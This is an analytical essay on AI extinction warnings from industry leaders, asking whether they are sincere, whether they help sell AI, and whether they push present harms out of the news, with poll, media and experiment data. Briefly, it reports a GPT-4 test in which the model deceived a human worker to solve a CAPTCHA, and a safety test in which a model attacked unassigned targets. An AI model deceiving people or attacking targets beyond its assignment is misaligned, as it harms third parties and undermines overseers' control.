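Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. That year's models were too weak to hack or deceive much, and he compared studying them for such dangers to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to use that time for alignment, testing,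 more careful operations, and interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model).

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast. He also thought that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, which makes the essay weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but remarked that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead. That would leave the recursive loop running inside the laboratories, which was the first thing Amodei said he feared.

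Even some of the essay's critics thought Amodei meant what he wrote. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considered the plan flawed but Amodei mostly honest, because he had called for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, but still wrote, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying." Karpf thought the concern was real but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

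### A small chance of a very large loss

There is an argument for putting sincere warnings on the front page even if they are probably wrong. Newspapers report many dangers that probably won't happen, such as a hurricane with a small chance of reaching land, and on this argument the space they give a danger should depend on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is.

A rough way to compare dangers is to multiply the chance of each by the number of people it would kill. The figures below for familiar risks are invented, and the AI rows assume a world population of eight billion.

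| Danger over the next ten years | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crashes | Near certain | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| A large regional war | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| A severe pandemic | 20% | 20 million | 4 million |
| Extinction by AI, at 1% | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Extinction by AI, at 10% | 10% | 8 billion | 800 million |

If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk is 1%, and the expected death toll is still twenty times that of the pandemic. The Irish Times cites a much lower estimate from a group of 89 experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, who put the chance of extinction by AI before the end of the century at 0.38%. That comes to about 30 million expected deaths, or some four million a decade if the risk is spread evenly, which is level with the pandemic. An editor can therefore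 decide that the subject is important without first settling which estimate is right.

The same multiplication can also justify covering baseless claims. If someone with no evidence announces a one-in-a-million chance that something will kill everybody, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and by this argument the claim should get more coverage than the airliners. The argument therefore needs a reason to think the probability isn't made up. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, doubts that there is one. He calls the estimates "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). But he and his colleagues also concluded in an earlier paper that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out",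 which gives the warnings more support than most baseless claims have.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall took the warnings seriously without relying on the percentages, which he compared to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. He thought left-leaning critics were too quick to say "I don't buy it", because developers were rapidly advancing a technology that acts far faster than people and often does things its makers did not intend. His reasoning seems a sounder basis for a front-page story than the table, since reporters can investigate whether it is true.

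Other people doubt the warnings because they have lived through earlier ones, but surviving a danger is poor evidence that it was imaginary. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer recalls practising hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles and later hearing that climate change would kill everyone, and is a little sceptical of the latest apocalypse, though less so than before. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% in each of four decades, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still have been about two in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

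None of this justifies reporting the warnings as fact. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, thinks the warnings deserve attention when they come from people who helped build the systems, but wants editors to keep the word "could". How prominently to run a story is a separate decision from how certain to make it sound, so an editor can put a story at the top of the page and still write in the headline that experts disagree.

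### Why they keep building

The hardest question for anyone who thinks the companies' leaders are sincere is why they keep building AI. Smith asked why a person would make something that he thought had a 25% chance of wiping out his species. Amodei has given that figure for things going "really, really badly". Smith could think of two reasons. The builders might believe that somebody else would do it anyway, or that AI would make them immortal if it didn't kill them.

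The hope of cures clearly moves Amodei, though he has not promised anyone immortality. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has reason to believe that delaying it would also lead to deaths.

The usual answer, though, is about less careful competitors. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the front than to leave the field to others. Marks gave a less flattering explanation, that developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. The admission about commercial incentives is hard to explain as publicity.

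Amodei gives a fuller account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that a careful company can make the others more careful. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. A leading company has more of this influence, so Anthropic tries to lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might develop the technology first. He writes that if he ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

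Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example also encourages everyone else to race. Invented numbers show how this could raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careless company gets there first and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if its joining makes everyone hurry, and the two risks rise to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, higher than if it had stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers. Whether joining helps also depends on how much safer a careful developer's superintelligence would be, and according to Hubinger, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one.

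Other replies concern competition with China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. He welcomes Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. His colleagues add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American laboratories would also slow China's, because Chinese companies benefit from capable American models.

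Statements from the US and China give the competitor argument some support. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government has the other's refusal as a reason not to slow down.

Coxon's objection would stand even if Anthropic's calculation were correct. He called the plan "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. Speaking to The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who took risks that fell mostly on other people.

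Someone can accept all these objections and still think that Amodei is frightened. People often do things they believe are dangerous, especially when they expect to do them better than anyone else and stand to gain a great deal. The fact that he continues to build AI is a reason to doubt how much that fear guides his decisions. It is a weaker reason to doubt Hubinger and Marks, who work on making the systems safer, and no reason to doubt Hinton or Yudkowsky, who are not building AI.

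## The case that the warnings sell the product

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for a habit he disliked in other critics of technology. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." A company exaggerates what its product can do, and the critic believes the exaggeration and warns of terrible consequences, so both tell the public that the product works.

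Software sold as able to read people's emotions is an example. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, says that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation. The paper calls this "a wishful worry", since the software would have to work before it could manipulate anyone. A law against mass manipulation would not have helped a job applicant whom the software wrongly marked as dishonest. Campaigners eventually persuaded the drafters to focus on harms that were actually happening.

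Vinsel used "criti-hype" to criticise critics, but some people now apply the word to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". By that definition, Evan Hubinger is guilty of criti-hype for giving his 10% figure, whereas Vinsel's definition covers a journalist who credulously repeats it.

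Both definitions assume that the claims are inflated. If AI really might kill everyone, a warning about it is accurate criticism whether or not it helps sales, so anyone who uses the word has to show separately that the claims go beyond the evidence. Richard Seymour tries to do this in the Jacobin article. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers may describe it as having goals because this helps them predict its output, but he thinks the extinction story treats those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. His argument weakens the warnings less than it seems to, because a system can do harm without having goals in his sense. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, is sceptical of the percentages but suggests that ability, access and a badly constrained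 objective may be enough.

### How fear might help to sell AI

Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch often mean several things at once. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists benefits companies may get from talk of extinction, including good publicity, investment and favourable laws. The case is easier to judge as four claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false: that danger implies power, that inevitability discourages resistance, that frightened people will trust whoever promises to build AI safely, and that strict rules hurt smaller rivals.

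Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can cause extinction. He jokes that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails".

For the warnings to bring in money, customers must treat them as evidence of an ability they can use. The ability to design viruses, for example, doesn't help a company process its invoices. The customers and investors the warnings attract must also be worth more than those they frighten away. The warnings seem likelier to work on investors, who are paying for what AI may become, than on a firm that can try a chatbot for a month and see whether it is any good.

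Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The adverts he describes offer help with a book club, a child's fan letter or a eulogy. Companies may tell investors something different, but in their advertising to consumers they seem to promise convenience, which doesn't suggest that they think fear attracts subscribers.

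The claim that AI is inevitable serves more to discourage opponents than to attract customers, since there is little point in objecting to AI if it is coming regardless. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry combines a myth of super-smart men with a story that technical progress is practically a law of nature.

Ball draws on Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who used to work on AI ethics at Google. She thinks AI encourages people to see themselves as faulty machines, and that people who see themselves this way naturally look for a better machine. She told The Herald that people who find the world overwhelming are tempted to let machines take care of it, and that we then "lose the ability to chart our own course". In *The AI Mirror*, a Nonprofit Quarterly interview about her book of the same name, she calls AI "more of a marketing term than a scientific term".

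Vallor's argument is about deferring to machines in general and does not depend on forecasts of extinction. Extinction warnings would discourage resistance only if they persuaded people that nobody can stop AI. Anthropic's "calculated bet" does rest on the idea that powerful AI may be coming regardless. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments can and should stop it, which gives readers who believe them a reason to resist.

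*Views on AI aren't binary* sums up the appeal to trust as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". The laboratories' history gives this some support. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in an interview that each new laboratory began with the idea that it would be safer. DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman discussed OpenAI as a more responsible DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not think it was safe enough. Seymour observes that the risk in this way becomes the justification for building AI.

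This pitch works only if customers and officials believe that AI is dangerous and that one company is unusually careful with it, and if they care enough about safety to award contracts on that basis. The September warnings supported the first belief but weakened the second. A rival's sales team could have quoted what Coxon and Hubinger wrote about Anthropic.

The claim about rules depends on how compliance costs compare with revenue. Suppose a new law required testing that cost every developer $20 million a year. A laboratory with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, also cannot monitor every user or take back a copy, so a rule requiring either would effectively ban such models.

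Bode predicts a lot of "protectionist new AI laws" in 2027. For the warnings to produce such laws, legislators would have to respond with rules that cover small firms as well as large ones, since a law that covered only the most expensive models would mainly burden the leading laboratories. *Views on AI aren't binary* also records a nearly opposite suspicion, that companies call for regulation of future catastrophes to escape regulation of the "lesser" technologies they already sell. The laboratories would be expected to support strict laws that apply now if Bode is right, but only laws about systems that nobody has built if the other suspicion is right.

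### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The press ran headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students had built and published their own version.

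The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* presents this as a warning that came to nothing and made people more curious about what OpenAI was building. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove the caution was pointless, since the delay might have helped. But that is less likely given the students' version, which made a model of that size available to anyone who wanted one more than two months before OpenAI released its own. The publicity can't have been meant to win customers for GPT-2, which was not for sale, although OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the month after the warning.

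Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. It said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave access to a few companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could protect their software first. The Straits Times noted the slick video released with the announcement, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool with restricted access. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had concluded that the danger was real or had noticed that the marketing worked.

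GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. OpenAI began a general release, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

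In both 2019 and 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built something powerful, kept part of it back and at first asked the public to take its word for the danger. But it withheld GPT-2 itself and later released it for free, whereas it put Astra on sale and withheld one set of abilities. The Astra warning was also much better founded. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were guesses about what people might do with fluent text. By the time it warned about Astra, its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and a government body soon published measurements that outsiders could assess. OpenAI also had more to gain commercially from the Astra warning, because it now had customers, some of whom might pay for access to the restricted features.

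In both announcements, OpenAI said it was worried that people would misuse the model, and it did not warn of extinction in either. The claim that danger implies power fits warnings about misuse better than warnings about extinction. A model that can find a hidden flaw in an operating system is useful to the company that has to repair it, so a warning about the model also describes a selling point. Extinction warnings are mostly about AI that its owner cannot control, and few buyers would pay extra for a model that attacks targets nobody assigned to it, because that is a defect.

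### Intent and effect

People who argue that the warnings sell the product disagree about whether this is deliberate. Bode thinks it is. He writes that the technology industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate" and that doomsday talk serves several purposes, including overstating what the software can do, preparing the ground for new laws, distancing executives from their bad choices and distracting the public. He also says that the September coverage relied on baseless remarks by chief executives and the "vibes" of Jacob Coxon. But Coxon had resigned and accused two companies of recklessness, which would be an odd thing for a marketing plan to rely on.

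Others also allege that the companies stoke fear deliberately. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that they promote FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) "to manufacture public trust", though salespeople traditionally spread FUD about a competitor's product, not their own. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says that "the paranoia is the marketing", and points to Altman's description of the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Jones cites the industry's record of failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. That record is a good reason to distrust forecasts from technology executives, but Gates was promising something pleasant, so his example is not evidence that they use fear to sell.

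Much of this argument infers that companies issue warnings to sell their products from the fact that the warnings help sales. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) has more specific evidence. It examines a story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document that describes the model's training and failures. In the story, which Yuval Noah Harari has often retold, the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. The article points out that OpenAI's account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, which made the model seem more independent than it was. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, so the article asks why one would make its product sound scarier than it is, and suggests that doing so may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

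The omission is better evidence than a list of things the company might gain, because anyone can check it by comparing the system card with a fuller account of the test. But it does not establish the motive, since a worried researcher who wanted readers to take the risk seriously might have left out the same details.

Serazio considers the hand-wringing of Coxon and Amodei part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", so his claim is about its effect rather than their motives. He quotes Coxon's assurance that his post was not a marketing stunt and replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", since the risks of AI and the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale can both be real. He also notes that the 2023 pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The letter clearly did not scare investors off, but ChatGPT's popularity could have attracted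 them without it.

Seymour likewise does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* said in 2023 that a cynic could see the warnings of Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as a way to stay in the news and look like futurist gurus, but added that "they might actually believe it, too". *Views on AI aren't binary* says that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. Ball suspects that the industry has spread the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes the myth itself.

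Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, compared the people behind the 2023 pause letter to a would-be street fighter who relies on his friends to hold him back. "It's just a form of bluffing," he wrote in an essay quoted in CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk*. Bluffing implies deliberate deception, but Rushkoff also told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them." His comparison fits a company that was about to train a larger model, but not signatories such as Russell and Bengio, who weren't about to build one.

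Serazio's argument is easier to defend than Bode's, partly because it claims less. Evidence that the warnings are sincere greatly weakens Bode's argument but hardly affects Serazio's, because Amodei's fear may help sell Claude even if he didn't invent it for that purpose.

### Selling something that may kill the buyer

The usual reply is that few industries sell a product by saying it may kill the buyer. Car makers do not advertise crashes, and tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. Fast Company asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by warning that it might destroy attention spans or undermine democracy. It cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents said AI's risks were not worth its potential benefits, and doubts that frightening people is "a winning brand strategy". Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, which counts against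 the idea that the warnings are winning over the public.

Seymour concedes that this seems "a strange publicity gambit" but says this is exactly what criti-hype means. Naming the tactic does not explain why it would work. The Straits Times offers a psychological explanation. Studies going back to the 1940s show that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. A car salesman who admits that the engine is noisy may well seem more trustworthy when he praises the brakes, but it is less clear that admitting the brakes might fail would help him sell more cars.

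A better answer is that AI differs from cigarettes in who bears the risk. A smoker can avoid most of the danger by not buying cigarettes. A company that refuses to buy AI is as exposed to extinction as one that buys it, and may lose business to competitors. The danger is also supposed to come from future models, while the customer is buying today's. Fear of extinction therefore gives a single customer little reason to refuse, and the power implied by the warnings may be a reason to buy. Voters acting together, however, can demand a pause or block a data centre, even if none of them could reduce the risk alone. The same warning could therefore bring an AI company both new contracts and hostile legislation.

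## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The warnings may also help AI companies by keeping other subjects out of the news. In the second week of September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said that AI development should slow down. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because opposition to the harms AI was already doing had begun to unite left and right. People were fighting data centres, and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Whatever the three men believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid harms that people already knew about.

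This distraction argument doesn't depend on whether a warning wins customers or whether the speaker believes it, because the warning can take up news time either way.

### The argument

News programmes have limited time and newsrooms have a limited number of reporters who understand AI, so covering extinction can reduce coverage of problems that don't require superintelligent AI. In Prospect, Philip Ball lists several such problems, including AI-generated junk online, the theft of intellectual property, data centres' energy use, the hidden toll on people who prepare data, and lost jobs. One of his biggest worries is that society's infatuation with AI gives power to an industry that seems to care less and less about privacy or democracy. Lennard adds military AI, and names Musk and Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, among the people in charge of such technology.

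Ball also thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, so critics should challenge the framing rather than argue about probabilities. If a television interview is about whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 1%, the producer has no reason to invite someone who studies the people who label data for AI companies and has no opinion on the number. Viewers then never hear about those workers, even if nobody meant to silence the researcher. Emily Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies were saying "look over here", and never mind "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her remarks.

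Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, thinks the companies also gain legally. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said their leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". For example, a company whose chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose has arguably sold a defective product, and courts already handle such cases. If the public sees the chatbot as an early superintelligence, ordinary product law may seem inadequate, and the company can ask for special treatment. Ball quotes a related worry from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, that by regulating "a future fantasy" we "give up on the hard work of governing the technology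 in front of us".

The best-known version of the argument is a reply to the 2023 pause letter, which had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth colleague. In a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was slightly unfair, because the watermarks the letter proposed are a response to synthetic media.

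They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes a machine seem responsible for what its builders do. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

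The argument soon spread beyond AI ethics. In 2023 the scientific journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Even if talk of extinction brought in investment, and not just ChatGPT, the money would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. Companies also have reason to care about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

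Researchers can test the claim that stories about extinction displace stories about present harms in the news, and the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about those harms.

### What the press covered

Whether extinction coverage displaces coverage of present harms depends on whether displacement means fewer stories about those harms or a smaller share of AI stories. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one month, with 5 on extinction and 40 on present harms. The next month it runs 300, with 60 on extinction and 90 on present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number has more than doubled. Someone who thinks the public has a fixed amount of attention will look at the share, while someone who wants the public to know about biased software may be satisfied with the increase in stories.

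Industry dominated coverage of AI before extinction was a regular subject. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University, examined 760 articles published by six British news outlets over eight months that year. Nearly 60% were tied to the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This supports Ball's complaint that the industry sets the terms of the debate. But 2018 was a fairly quiet year for extinction warnings, so product news must have taken up much of the space that critics wanted.

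In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, with ChatGPT's release in the middle. They used software to label the "semantic frames" in each of 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is the kind of situation a word brings to mind. For instance, "warning" brings to mind somebody who warns and something they warn about.

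The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it, and the warning frame became three times as common. The number of articles about AI also rose, from 132 a month to 842. The sites therefore published nearly 380 articles a month that touched on danger, up from about 50.

Ryazanov and colleagues then had two people independently classify 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Vague or unspecified threats from AI, the category closest to talk of extinction, roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% on one count and from 16% to 30.5% on the other. The rest of the sentences that blamed AI concerned specific dangers, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and their share also grew,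 from 22% to 36% on one count and from 15% to 37% on the other. The share of sentences in which AI was harmless, balanced or helpful fell.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, at least in those six months. But the study period ended the day after the extinction statement of May 2023, so it missed nearly all coverage of the statement. The study also left out newspapers with paywalls, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. A rise in stories about exam cheating would not satisfy somebody who wants coverage of weapons or labour conditions.

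Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered a longer period and counted existential risks separately. They gathered English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list and categorize the negative effects of AI that each article reported, and it found such effects in 16,312 articles.

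| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

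Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk, though an article could fall into several categories. Africa had the least coverage of existential risk of any region and the most coverage of societal risk. On these figures, extinction was a minor subject and could not have crowded most present harms out of the news.

The environment is the exception, with almost four articles on existential risk for every one on environmental harm. Outlets the researchers classed as right-wing mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Talk of extinction could produce this pattern by distracting from environmental harm, but the outlets' politics could explain it just as well. An editor with little interest in carbon emissions might not print more about them even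 if nobody had mentioned extinction. The articles also predate the 2026 fights over data centres, which probably brought the environment much more coverage.

The figures are approximate. GPT-4o did poorly on the full set of categories, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 would mean complete agreement with human readers. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the examples that people had identified. Even if existential risk were twice as common as they estimated, it would have appeared in fewer than half as many articles as legal and rights-related risk. A more serious problem is that the categories are broad. The societal category consists mainly of economic risks and deception, so one can infer little from its size about how often reporters wrote about military AI or the workers who label data.

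The same three researchers used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from six countries. It covers the same period and uses the same news database, so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows how much the results depend on the categories. With a list of seven kinds of risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model agreed with human readers far more often, scoring 0.90. Extinction came under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20% of American articles. Because that category also includes chatbots with flimsy safeguards, the 20% would overstate how much of the coverage was about extinction.

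In the American part of the sample, stories about discrimination made up 36.1% of right-wing coverage and 24.9% of left-wing coverage. Many of the right-wing examples were about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, so the higher share doesn't mean that conservative outlets had taken up Gebru's cause. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error.

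All these counts give a paragraph far down a website the same weight as a front page. The two by Allaham and colleagues also average over nearly three years of coverage, so they would not show whether extinction pushed other subjects aside for a few weeks in the spring of 2023. They also end almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned. To find out whether his warning displaced other coverage, somebody would have to count stories about surveillance, labour, weapons and data centres in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026, and record where each one appeared. They would also need to separate out stories that mention both extinction and one of these subjects, because an article about Coxon that goes on to discuss data centres may have brought that subject new readers.

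### What readers cared about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

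The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening text, with one group reading about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what each group read would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

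Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

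As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen too. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate risks | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
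|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (out of 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability (out of 10) | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (out of 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (out of 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is the probability of getting a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. These P values include a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, three or four of the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered would be expected to pass the usual threshold by luck.

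Only one of the seven results is a fall. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the result only just missed the threshold. The fall did not recur in June. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. However, half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were. Britons may have reacted differently, and repeating the experiment in Britain would show whether they do.

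The study was probably large enough to detect any sizeable effect. Working backwards from the uncorrected June figures gives a rough 95% range for the effect on each of the three ratings out of ten, and none of the ranges extends below about −0.2. If the headlines made Americans less worried about immediate harms, the drop was probably less than a fifth of a point.

Some readers have taken the result further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says that information about existential risk seems to "clearly increase" concern about immediate risks. The increase in February was convincing, but those in May and June could easily be chance. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

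The post also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, who responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out, so its experiments were not what persuaded him.

The experiments also didn't test the effect of repeated coverage. Each participant read five headlines and answered questions in one sitting, whereas a regular viewer in September 2026 might have heard about extinction every evening for weeks. Repetition could add to a small effect, or people might get used to the subject and stop noticing it. Experiments this short can't show which of these happens.

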